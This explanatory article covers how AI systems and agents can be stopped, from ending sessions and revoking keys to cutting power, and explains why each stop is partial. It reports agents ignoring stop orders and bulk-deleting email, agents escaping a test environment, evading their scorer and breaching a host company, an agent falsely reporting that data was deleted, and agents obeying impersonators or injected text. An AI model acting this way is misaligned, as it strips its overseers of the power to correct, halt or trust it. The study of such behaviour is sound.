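# What Unplugging an AI System Means: Ending Sessions, Revoking Access, Stopping Processes and Destroying Infrastructure

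## The parts of a deployed AI system and what it takes to remove one

"Unplugging" an AI system is an informal name for several ways of stopping it from outside, whatever it is producing at the time. A user can close a conversation. A company can cancel the account through which its software reaches a model. Engineers can shut down the processes that run the model, its developer can delete the file that contains it, and a data-centre operator can cut the electricity. These acts stop different things and are available to different people, and most leave some part of the system running or ready to run again.

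*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a visit to the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office where officials asked, "If it gets too dangerous, can we just unplug it?" The answer is yes for a single machine, such as a laptop that holds the only copy of an AI model. Unplugging the laptop and removing its battery stops the processor, and with it the model and the program using it. The laptop then stays off until its owner turns it on. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses the red button beside an escalator to illustrate such a simple stop. Anyone can see the hazard, pressing the button needs neither expertise nor permission, and stopping the stairs is generally safe.

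A model that a company rents over the internet has no single power cord. Its parts sit in different buildings and belong to different firms. Engineers have designed many of those parts so that the loss of one machine goes unnoticed, which makes the service more reliable but also harder to unplug. According to *Can't we just unplug it?*, software engineers consider a "single point of failure" a damning flaw in a design, and they plan explicitly for somebody pulling the power supply from some of their machines.

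### The parts, and a purchasing agent

A hypothetical furniture maker uses an AI agent to buy timber, screws and packaging. The company pays the developer of the agent's underlying model to use it. It did not train the model and has no copy of it.

Training the model produced a file of learned numbers, called the weights. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model to produce outputs, which engineers call inference. The developer keeps copies of the weights on inference servers, machines with specialised processors that load the weights into memory, take in text and return text. These servers are in five cloud regions. A region is a group of data centres in one part of the world that a cloud provider runs separately from its other groups, so that a fire or power failure in one place leaves the rest working. Each region has its own copy of the weights, so at least five copies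 are normally in use, not counting backups.

None of these servers is reserved for the furniture maker's agent. One set of weights can serve many customers at once, and each running use of the model on one task or conversation is called an instance. While one instance works through an order for screws, others on the same machine may be drafting letters or checking code for other customers. A session is one exchange with the model that has a definite start and end, together with the text and state that the service keeps for it.

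The buying happens through the agent program, ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and carries out the actions requested in the model's outputs. The furniture maker runs this program on its own account with a cloud provider. In a typical purchase, the program sends the model a stock list and an instruction to keep eight weeks of timber in the yard. The model returns text that asks for quotes from three sawmills. The program e-mails the sawmills, waits, puts their replies into its next request, and gets back text that names a sawmill and a quantity. It then places the order on the sawmill's website, instructs the bank to pay, and records the purchase in the company's ledger.

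The agent's tools are the e-mail, website, bank and ledger. To use them, the program needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that let a user or program into an account. The program also keeps a memory, a set of files that outlasts any one session and holds notes such as which sawmill delivers late.

The split between model and program matters for every kind of stop. As Perez points out, a model asked to send an e-mail only produces a request, and the program that holds the account has to send the message. Even output in which a model resists its own shutdown does nothing until the program executes it. The program is conventional software, so people can stop it by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection.

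*Scaling Managed Agents*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes how these parts came to be separate in the company's service for hosting agents. In the first version, the session, the agent program and the sandbox (the workspace in which code written by the model runs) shared one container, a sealed-off bundle of software on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. This was much like the laptop, where there is only one thing to kill, and Anthropic's engineers regarded it as a defect. They moved the session into a log outside the program and put credentials where the sandbox cannot reach them. If an agent program crashes now, a new one can fetch the log and resume from the last recorded event. Customers of this service define the task and the tools while Anthropic runs the agent, as Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains, so they control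 less of the system than the furniture maker does.

### Six places to halt a running agent

Perez, a professor of law at Bar-Ilan University, counts at least six places where someone can halt an agentic system, and finds that a halt at any one of them is only partial.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | The model's developer | The model generates nothing further | Instructions already issued may still go through |
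| Tool interfaces | The company that deploys the agent | The program loses a tool | The program may retry, substitute another tool or take another route |
| The program's server | The deploying company or its cloud provider | The agent program stops | The model serves everyone else, and the program can start again on another server |
| The model's servers | The model's developer | The model stops answering requests | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued |
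| Compute hardware | The chip maker or a regulator | The processors become unavailable | Chips already in use, since export controls govern acquisition and not operation |
| Power supply | The utility or the data centre | The equipment on that supply stops | Effects on other systems; the logs may be corrupt |

Control of the furniture maker's agent is divided along these rows. The company can disconnect the tools and shut down the program's server. The developer can stop the model's output or its servers. Others control the chips and the electricity, which are in five different places. According to Perez's analysis, the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop only part of the system.

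Often a customer can shut down its own program and leave the model running without harm. If a furniture maker's agent starts ordering ten times the timber the company needs, the company can shut down the program's server, and it doesn't matter that the model still serves other customers. If the fault is in the model itself, the furniture maker can protect only itself this way. The developer can stop the model for everyone, but that leaves each customer's program running, along with any tool calls it had just issued.

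Each of the six sites either runs something or supplies the means to run it. Weights in storage, session logs, memory files and credentials do not run, so they have no row in the table, yet people can restart a system from them. Credentials are easy to overlook. Anthropic says it moved them out of the sandbox because an attacker who obtains the tokens can start fresh, unrestricted sessions and hand work to them. Perez does not claim the list is complete, and a footnote adds one more site, the channel through which agents communicate with one another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing exchanged messages through a shared repository of software components that OpenAI had meant them only to read.

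Halting an agent at any site does not undo what it has already done beyond its own servers. These residual effects include messages, orders, payments, calendar entries and changed records. Some are complete when the agent stops, and others are still under way, such as a bank transfer that clears overnight. Perez compares the problem to shutting down a chemical plant, where operators bring the process to rest in a set order because an abrupt halt can cause a dangerous release. Staff stopping an agent have to find each scheduled task and each instruction already sent, and close them one at a time. The furniture maker would cancel orders with the sawmills, ask the bank to recall payments and correct the ledger. To do this it needs the session log, which is the best list of what the agent did and which a sudden power cut may destroy.

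### Telling an interruption from a removal

Five groups of acts go by the name of unplugging, here in rough order from the mildest to the most drastic:

- Ending a session, or telling the system to stop, closes one exchange or asks the system to halt itself.
- Revoking access cancels the credentials or accounts through which people and programs reach the model, or through which someone rents the computers it runs on.
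- Terminating processes shuts down running software, whether the agent program or the programs that perform inference.
- Dealing with copies of the weights means withdrawing a model from service, deleting the file, or trying to reach copies that other people hold.
- Cutting power, disabling chips and destroying data centres all take away the hardware.

These acts differ in whether they stop the system's output, whether they stop its actions, whether the system can restart without a new human decision, and whether a copy survives elsewhere.

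The model's output and the program's actions can stop separately. If the developer closes one of its five regions, neither stops, because its routing software sends the furniture maker's requests to the other four. If the company revokes the bank credential, payments stop but the model keeps producing text, and the program may place the next order on credit. If the developer halts the model in every region, output ends at once, but an e-mail the program has already queued still goes out.

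A part that has been stopped may start again, because engineers build services to restart. In the hosting service that Anthropic describes, when a sandbox container dies, the agent program catches the failure as an error and passes it back to Claude. If Claude's next output calls for another try, the service can set up a new container from a standard recipe without any human step. An orchestrator, which is software that keeps a set number of server processes running, similarly replaces inference servers that stop, and it needs no output from a model to do so. A timer can also restart a program. If the furniture maker's cloud account starts the agent program every Monday at six, then killing the program on Friday stops it only until Monday.

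A copy is "elsewhere" if it is outside the control of the people who ordered the stop. A contractor who kept the purchasing program, its memory files and a working key could run the same agent from another office. A thief or business partner may have a copy of the model's weights, and anyone may download and run an open-weight model.

An interruption is a stop after which the system can resume without anyone rebuilding it. A system is removed when no copy is running, nothing will restart by itself, and no copy is outside the control of those who ordered the stop. By that standard, the owner of the unplugged laptop did remove the system, because the file on the disk is the only copy and won't run unless the owner decides to run it. A developer that withdraws a model everywhere and locks the only remaining weights in its own archive has also removed it, and only the developer can reverse the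 removal. Removing a system doesn't undo the effects of what it did earlier, so a company may remove an agent completely and still owe a sawmill for timber the agent ordered.

Removing an AI agent does not remove the model it runs on. The furniture maker can remove its purchasing agent by stopping the program, canceling the timer, revoking the credentials and making sure that no contractor has a copy. The model will still answer everyone else. The developer would have to remove the model, and it can do so completely only while it controls every copy of the weights.

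### What makes a system hard to unplug

The four questions apply once somebody has decided to act. Some systems would prevent shutdown before that point, or make it very damaging. *Can't we just unplug it?* lists six properties that have this effect: rapidity, imperceptibility, robustness, dependence, defence and expansionism. Enough of any one can make a system very hard to unplug. The essay focuses on mechanics and leaves aside whether an AI system would have an incentive to avoid shutdown.

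Rapidity means that the system gains power or influence faster than people can react, even if they have every switch within reach. In a small-scale example from Perez, an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Imperceptibility means that people do not notice the system's growing power, or do not recognise its harmful ends, until it is too late. Both properties delay the order to stop, so even a perfect switch may not be pressed in time.

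Robustness is redundancy, such as that provided by five regions and an orchestrator. Stopping such a system requires finding every point of failure and acting on each one. The essay offers no remedy, and it is hard to see a cheap one, since customers pay for this redundancy. Expansionism covers growth and copying, and it tends to lead to the other properties. Software is easy to copy, so people may do the copying as well as the system itself.

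Defence means that the system resists or deters attempts to disable it. The essay expected this mostly from later, more capable systems. Perez argues that the July 2026 incident shows strategic resistance now happens outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, tried to evade the program that scored them, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The incident is good evidence that agents can get round containment, but weaker evidence that they can resist being stopped, because Hugging Face detected and ended the intrusion without knowing where it came from.

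Dependence can make a system hard to unplug even if the system does not resist. If the furniture maker has let its human buyers go, stopping the agent also stops the timber supply, and the people who would lose by that have a reason to object. So it matters who the officials mean by "we" when they ask about unplugging the system. *Can't we just unplug it?* expected the most immediate difficulties to come from this dependence, and the pressure to keep systems running to come perhaps as much from emotional attachment as from money.

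## Ending a session or telling the system to stop

Closing a chat window is the mildest way to stop an AI system, and with an ordinary chatbot it ends at most one instance. Suppose a clerk at the furniture maker asks a chat service to compare two grades of plywood and closes the browser tab halfway through the answer. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some services cancel the request when the connection drops, so the server never computes the next token. Others let the model finish and save the answer for when the clerk returns.

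While the model answers, the server keeps intermediate results for the conversation in its processors' memory. This key-value cache saves the server from reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token. Afterwards the server reuses that memory for other customers' requests, either at once or after holding it for a while in case the clerk writes again. The transcript usually stays in a database, as do any notes the service keeps about the clerk across conversations. If the clerk reopens the chat next week, the service sends the stored transcript back to the model, perhaps on a different server, and a new instance continues from it. The weights do not change, because inference only reads them.

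A session's text and an agent's long-term memory are stored separately, so clearing one leaves the other intact. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several AI agents e-mail accounts, files and a command line, and had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks, often trying to break them. One agent, Ash, had published the names of six researchers. When one of them complained, Ash removed the names from its memory files and reported that the record was gone, but the current session's conversation still contained them. Closing the session instead would have removed the conversation from the model's input but left the names in the memory files.

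### Closing the window on an agent

Ash ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to messaging apps, files, a command line and a scheduler. OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, runs on the owner's computer or a rented server, and the owner can send it instructions from a messaging app on a phone. Closing the app doesn't affect the gateway.

Several kinds of activity can continue after that. Every 30 minutes by default, the gateway sends the model a "heartbeat", a prompt to go through a checklist and act on anything that needs attention. The gateway also runs cron jobs, which are tasks scheduled for particular times and can have their own sessions. Background processes are ordinary programs that the agent has started and that may no longer need the model. An agent can also start sub-agents, which are further runs that work on part of a task. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*,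 each has its own session and counts as a background task.

Shapira and colleagues found that a casual request could set off such activity. A researcher who was not Ash's owner asked it to put a timestamp in a file and watch whether the file went stale. Ash wrote two scripts that would loop forever, started them in the background and reported that the setup was complete. In another test, a researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days, and Flux set up a cron job to check for new messages indefinitely. None of this required anyone to keep a window open. However, Shapira and colleagues add in a later version of the study that the agents rarely set up cron jobs unless their owner directed them to.

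Each kind of activity may need to be stopped separately. OpenClaw's `/stop` command aborts the current run, as the reference page *Slash commands* explains, while `/new` archives the session and opens a new one. Sub-agents have a separate kill command. For background processes, OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* advises the user to ask the agent to run a kill command, so this works only if the agent is still following instructions.

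Stopping the software only delays some of these tasks. According to OpenClaw, recently interrupted sub-agents resume from their saved transcripts after the gateway restarts. Anthropic's desktop agent Cowork had a similar feature in February, when the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted its documentation. If the app was closed when a scheduled task came due, Cowork skipped the task and ran it once the user reopened the app.

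### A stop button and a typed "stop"

A stop button acts on the agent program, which abandons its current call to the model and carries out no further requests from the model's output, regardless of what the model would have produced next. A typed "stop" is normally just more text in the model's input. It works only if the program delivers it and the model produces output that complies, while the earlier instructions, which may be long and emphatic, are still in the input.

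OpenClaw uses the same chat box for stop commands and messages to the model. If a whole message matches a phrase on a fixed list, such as "stop", "abort" or "please stop", the program treats it as a command and aborts the run. "Please stop deleting my e-mails" is not on the list, so by default the program passes it to the model as guidance at the next break between model calls. The owner can choose other settings, two of which hold new messages until the current run has ended, so the model would receive this request only after the work was done.

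The distinction also applies to a model's statements about itself. During the dispute over the published names, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding. It answered again whenever someone new addressed it, because the program called the model for each incoming message and Ash could not turn that off.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, described losing control of an OpenClaw agent. She had asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. In her posts, which Willison reproduces, she explains that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program condenses earlier text to fit the model's input limit. Her instruction to wait was lost as a result. This is a more mundane failure than the resistance that researchers look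 for in shutdown experiments, since the model can't follow an instruction that is no longer in its input.

Her screenshots show the agent running commands to delete old e-mail in bulk. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. She wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. It is unclear from the quoted posts whether she then pressed a stop button, closed the program or killed its process. Fortune (2026) and the security news site Krebs on Security (2026) both reported the incident from her posts, and neither reports an independent examination of the machine.

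A change to the software suggests why her messages failed. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026), numbered for the day after Willison's post, list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as new phrases that abort a run. The notes don't mention Yue, and she may have been running an older version. But two of her messages match the new phrases word for word, and before the change the program would probably have treated them as ordinary text. One command in the screenshots also carried a comment about looping until everything old was gone. If a long command was running, the model may not have received her messages until that command finished.

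The longer list would have helped Yue, but a frightened user still has to think of one of the right phrases. With a visible button on the phone that aborts the run, the user wouldn't need a phrase.

### Authenticating a stop

Yue's agent kept going when its owner told it to stop. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and stop when a stranger tells it to.

In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher impersonated Chris, the owner of an agent called Ash, by copying his display name on Discord, the chat platform where the agents received their instructions. Anyone can change a display name, but each Discord account also has a user ID that stays the same. In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash noticed that the ID did not match and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no history of the earlier conversation. There, Ash accepted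 the display name and began responding to privileged requests, including one to shut the system down.

It is less clear whether Ash ever shut down. The case summary lists system shutdown among the requests Ash complied with, but the screenshot caption describes it as only beginning to prepare one. Bau Lab's *Agents of Chaos*, a web page that tracks the agents' memory files, records two complete rewrites of Ash's memory ten minutes apart in the attack session, so Ash was still running for at least part of the attack. There is better evidence that the impostor had Ash overwrite its memory and instruction files, changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access. These changes are arguably worse for the owner than a shutdown, since the agent may keep running under someone else's orders.

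Shapira and colleagues present the case as proof that the attack is possible, without estimating how often it would work. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The setup also did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, under which only people the owner trusts should have direct access to the agent's chat channels.

Stop orders can also come from an agent that has itself been deceived. Another researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a written "constitution" that he could edit later, then added a special day on which Ash was to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording the text until Ash complied and sent manipulative emails to Flux. An agent that obeys any order to stop could be halted this way.

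Authentication means checking that an order comes from someone entitled to give it. Without it, a rival supplier could halt the furniture maker's purchasing agent before a price rise, or a burglar could halt an agent that watches security cameras. Perez makes the same point about the escalator button. Anyone can press it without cause, and the sudden halt can injure riders.

Checks can also lock out an owner who forgets a password in an emergency. It makes sense to require less proof for an order that only pauses the current run, which the owner can easily resume, than for one that deletes files or hands over control. The check is safer in the agent program than in the model. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's fixed user ID in the agent's instructions, which would have helped here, but they call this a partial remedy tied to one platform. It also still relies on the model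 to compare the IDs. A program could compare them, or require a cryptographic signature, before the model receives the message.

### Halting somebody else's agent

A website owner whose pages are being scraped by a stranger's agent cannot stop the agent directly and has no credentials for its account, but the owner does control the text the agent reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KillBench, a benchmark that measures whether such text can halt an agent in the middle of a harmful task.

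They used 550 harmful prompts across eight scenarios, including harassment, the collection of personal data and scanning for security holes. The agents browsed test websites, and the second page of each run contained a text meant to stop them. The models were GPT-5.2, Grok-4.3, Gemma4, Qwen3.6 and a Qwen3.5 variant whose refusal training had been stripped out. Some runs ended before the second page because the model refused the task by itself, so Lee and colleagues left those out of their main measure:

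halt rate = runs that halt on first reading the text ÷ runs that reach the text

If a model refuses 20 of 100 tasks on its own and halts when it reads the text in another 40, the halt rate is 40 of the remaining 80, or 50 per cent.

The highest halting rate was 98 per cent, for an agent that ran on Grok-4.3 and could also process images. AutoGuard, a text found by automated search, averaged 47 per cent across thirteen combinations of model and agent setup, and a handwritten order to stop averaged 46 per cent. Rates varied widely between models. Averaged over all the texts, GPT-5.2 halted in 46 per cent of runs and Gemma4 in 9 per cent. When the operator had told the agent in advance to ignore such signals, AutoGuard's rate fell to 16 per cent and the handwritten order's to 8 per cent. A malicious operator could easily add such an instruction.

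The texts also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. Lee and colleagues tested this with 250 harmless tasks on GPT-5.2. The harmful runs in the table include those in which the model refused before reaching the text, so their rates are lower than the halt rate defined above.

| Text on the page | Harmful runs halted on first reading it | Harmless tasks still completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 78.7% |
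| Handwritten order to stop | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice citing computer-misuse laws | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Character string optimised against another model | 6.1% | 48.4% |
| AutoGuard | 50.0% | 22.0% |

The handwritten order halted about half of the harmful runs and nearly all of the harmless ones. A shop that put it on every page would stop customers' shopping agents as well as scrapers. Lee and colleagues suggest placing such text only where most harm occurs, such as on payment pages and bulk-download links. This would block fewer harmless agents, though the text would be no better at distinguishing them from harmful ones.

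These figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a website could expect. The experimenters ensured that every agent that got far enough read the text, whereas a real agent might skip the page or process it differently. They ran each combination only once and tested only web agents. They measured whether an agent halted, not whether the harmful task would have succeeded.

The method's deeper weakness is that it relies on the same vulnerability as prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. Developers are trying to make agents ignore instructions from strangers, and an agent that does so will also ignore a website's order to stop. Lee and colleagues regard planted text as a stopgap until websites and agents share an authenticated channel for stating what agents may do. Such a channel would still work only if the agent's operator chose to honour it.

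### What these stops achieve

When the clerk closes the chat about plywood, the chatbot stops writing either immediately or when it finishes its answer. An ordinary chatbot takes no outside actions that would need to be stopped, so nothing else happens until the clerk returns. The developer still has the model's weights, and the service still has the transcript.

For the purchasing agent, closing the window stops neither the model's output nor the program's actions. A stop command that the program recognises ends both for the current run, though a background script could keep sending e-mails to sawmills and any orders already placed would stand. A typed request that the program doesn't recognise works only if the model produces output that follows it. None of these acts removes the timer that starts the agent on Monday at six, so it can resume without anyone deciding to restart it. They also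 leave all copies of the program, its memory files and the model's weights in place, so they are interruptions at most. To keep the agent from buying timber on Monday, the company has to cancel the timer or revoke the key that gives the program access to the model.

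## Revoking access to the model or to the computers it runs on

The furniture maker's key is a long string of characters that the model's developer issued when the company opened its account. The agent program attaches it to every request. Requests reach the model through a gateway, a server that stands between customers and the inference servers. (OpenClaw's central program has the same name but does a different job.) The gateway looks up the key in a database and checks that the key is valid and that the account is in good standing, within its quota and allowed to use the requested model. It then forwards the text to an inference server in one of the five regions.

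Someone at the furniture maker or the developer revokes the key by marking it as invalid in that database. When the agent program starts at six on Monday and sends its stock list, the gateway returns an error, and no inference server receives the text. The model keeps running for every other customer.

Revoking a key cuts off even copies of the program that nobody has found, unlike shutting down a server. The contractor who kept the purchasing program and a working key loses access to the model when the key stops working, wherever his office is. But a customer may hold several keys, and a spare one forgotten in a configuration file will still work. Gateways often store the results of recent key lookups for a few minutes to save time, so a revoked key can keep working briefly. The gateway also checks the key only when a request arrives, so an answer already in progress usually finishes.

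### From throttling to closing the service

A provider can refuse service partly or completely. The mildest measure is throttling, which caps how many requests or how much text an account may send per minute. If the purchasing agent places forty orders an hour, a cap might reduce that to two. This gives a person time to read the orders but doesn't stop the agent from buying.

Suspending a customer's account disables all its keys at once. This suits cases where one customer or its agent is at fault, though a determined customer can open a new account under another name.

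Withdrawing a model version affects every customer who uses it. Developers do this routinely, with long notice. OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that GPT-5 and o3 would stop accepting requests through its standard interface on 11 December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). After that date, requests for either model return an error. Google instead redirects requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones from 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). An error stops an agent until its owner edits the program or the program switches to a substitute model, whereas an agent whose requests are redirected carries on with a different model, and its owner may not notice.

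The last step is to close the service, so that the gateway refuses requests for every model. The models may still be available elsewhere, because developers also sell them through cloud companies. For example, Amazon's Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement schedules for Claude models.

Most of the technology for such controls already exists. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing models during inference, grouped into monitoring, verification and enforcement. He found that fifteen are based on technology already in commercial use. This rating means only that a major provider uses the underlying technology. The ratings are also largely his own judgement, since a second rater checked only seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

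The controls look much weaker against an opponent. Ansari judges them ready only if the deployer, the organisation that serves the model, cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. He lists users who spread their queries over many accounts among the threats, and he rates no mechanism adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The deployer runs the gateway, so revocation fails if the deployer is unwilling to refuse the requests. A key check does have one advantage over safeguards trained into the model. Ansari notes that further training can remove those safeguards, while controls outside the model can persist.

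### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models from all customers within hours of a government order. It had released them on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Both used the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful help with hacking.

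Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, called administration officials on Thursday evening about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called too, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours early on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

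The 90-minute deadline comes from Anthropic's account of that call. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* also reports it, citing a company spokesperson's statement to Politico. The written order came later, at 5:21 p.m., and took effect immediately. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

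The order, an export control, required Anthropic to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. It did not mention Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it could comply only by refusing everyone. A gateway can link a request to a key and an account, and perhaps a billing address, but none of these establishes nationality. A French engineer in Ohio may use the same company key as her American colleagues, and an agent program may send requests with nobody at the keyboard.

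The government seems to have intended this. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising the order meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. With such controls, a developer could obey a similar order by cutting off only some users.

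Willison (2026) recorded the cut-off with a script that sent "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute. At 9:57 p.m. the model returned a greeting. At 9:59 p.m. the request failed with error 404, the standard web code for "not found", and a message recommending another Claude model, Opus 4.8. A revoked key usually produces an authentication error instead, so Anthropic had withdrawn the model without disabling his account. For his key the change took about a minute, but it came more than seven hours after the deadline given by telephone and over four and a half hours after the written order. The reported calls between the company and the government suggest that the delay was due more to people than to engineering.

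Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, and customers kept their accounts. An agent built on Fable 5 kept its files, tools and timers, and its owner could restart it by changing the model name to Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not say what it did with the weights, but it must have kept them, because it brought the same models back 19 days later.

### The case for the order and the case against

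The order gave no details of the security concern, so accounts of the government's reasons come mostly from unnamed officials and their associates. The main reason was Amazon's report, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Media reports summarised by Nolan (2026) also mention concern about unauthorised Chinese access. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

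A source familiar with the government's thinking also complained of Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access itself. Administration officials claimed in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity. But a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the planned release and nobody had objected.

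Anthropic complied with the order and disputed it the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws found were minor and other public models could find them without any bypass. It added that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one would essentially halt new releases if the same standard applied across the industry. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

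Two weeks of testing strengthened Anthropic's case. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model that Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but others agreed with its position. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the response seemed far out of line with the findings. Cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration.

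Anthropic, then, has the stronger argument about what the jailbreak yielded. The officials' remark about the bar that Mythos set points to a different worry. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 behind classifiers, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A small hole in the classifiers matters more when the model behind them is more dangerous. This is a good reason to demand a quick repair, but a weaker one to cut off every user when, by Anthropic's account, the company had received only verbal evidence of the flaw. The directive also remains unpublished, and Perez notes that its legal basis is unstated.

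Access to the models returned in stages. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where, according to the US official, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency found its first changes inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. With the new classifier, the service also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and it sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

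On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's services. Access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft was to follow, and more partners were to get Mythos 5.

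### A commercial cut-off that never came

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI, moved more slowly. Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would wind down its contract to supply models to Cursor. It proposed to end access on 12 November, giving the longest notice the contract provided, and to supply no new models in the meantime.

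OpenAI gave trust as its reason. It wrote that Twitter had broken their contract after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI now belong to SpaceX. OpenAI also had only a limited time to cancel after the change of ownership.

The notice gave Cursor and its users 76 days to prepare. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said that OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of its user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users who wanted those models could enter their own key or go through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, so even a completed cut-off would have closed only the direct route. But users relying on a personal key would have lost several of Cursor's most convenient features, which need model access routed through Cursor itself, according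 to Popular AI's *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (2026).

On 12 November, OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and widens access to OpenAI's Astra models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI says the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, but it has not explained why it changed its mind.

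Long notice spares customers from losing access suddenly, but it would be useless against a dangerous agent, which could keep working for all 76 days or move to another supplier.

### Suspending a cloud account or withdrawing an agent's tools

The cloud provider can also revoke access to the computers by suspending the furniture maker's account for misuse or an unpaid bill. The agent program's server then stops, and so does the Monday timer. The provider usually keeps the stored files for a while, so the furniture maker can resolve the problem and start again.

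Suspending the developer's account would do far more. If the developer rents its inference servers from one cloud company, that company can cut off every customer's access to the model at once. If the developer rents from several, each can shut off only the servers it provides.

This position makes cloud companies attractive to people who design AI rules. Ansari cites Heim and colleagues, who argue that these companies can secure systems, keep records, verify compliance and enforce rules. He also cites a proposal by Egan and Heim that the United States require them to check the identity of customers developing advanced AI, much as banks do with depositors. These checks suit training better than inference, because training involves large, identifiable customers who book long jobs, while inference consists of many small requests, many of them from programs. Monitoring individual requests also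 intrudes more on users' privacy.

The agent's owner can instead leave the model alone and revoke the credentials for the agent's tools. The furniture maker would cancel the bank token first, then the sawmill logins and the e-mail password. The program keeps running, so staff can read its log and see what it is trying to do. This is often the best first step when an agent does its damage through a few known accounts, because it stops the most harmful actions quickly and destroys no evidence.

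Revoking access works only if staff find every credential. Changing a password does not always end a session that is already logged in. An agent with access to a mailbox may be able to use it to reset other passwords, or may have created more keys. A company with an up-to-date list of its agent's credentials can cancel them in minutes, but without a list, staff have to compile one while the agent is still working.

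### Cutting off agents on users' own machines

These measures don't help much with agents running on many private computers. Ten thousand people might run the same agent program at home, as OpenClaw's users do. If a faulty update made it delete their e-mail, no cloud provider could suspend those computers, and perhaps nobody would have a list of them.

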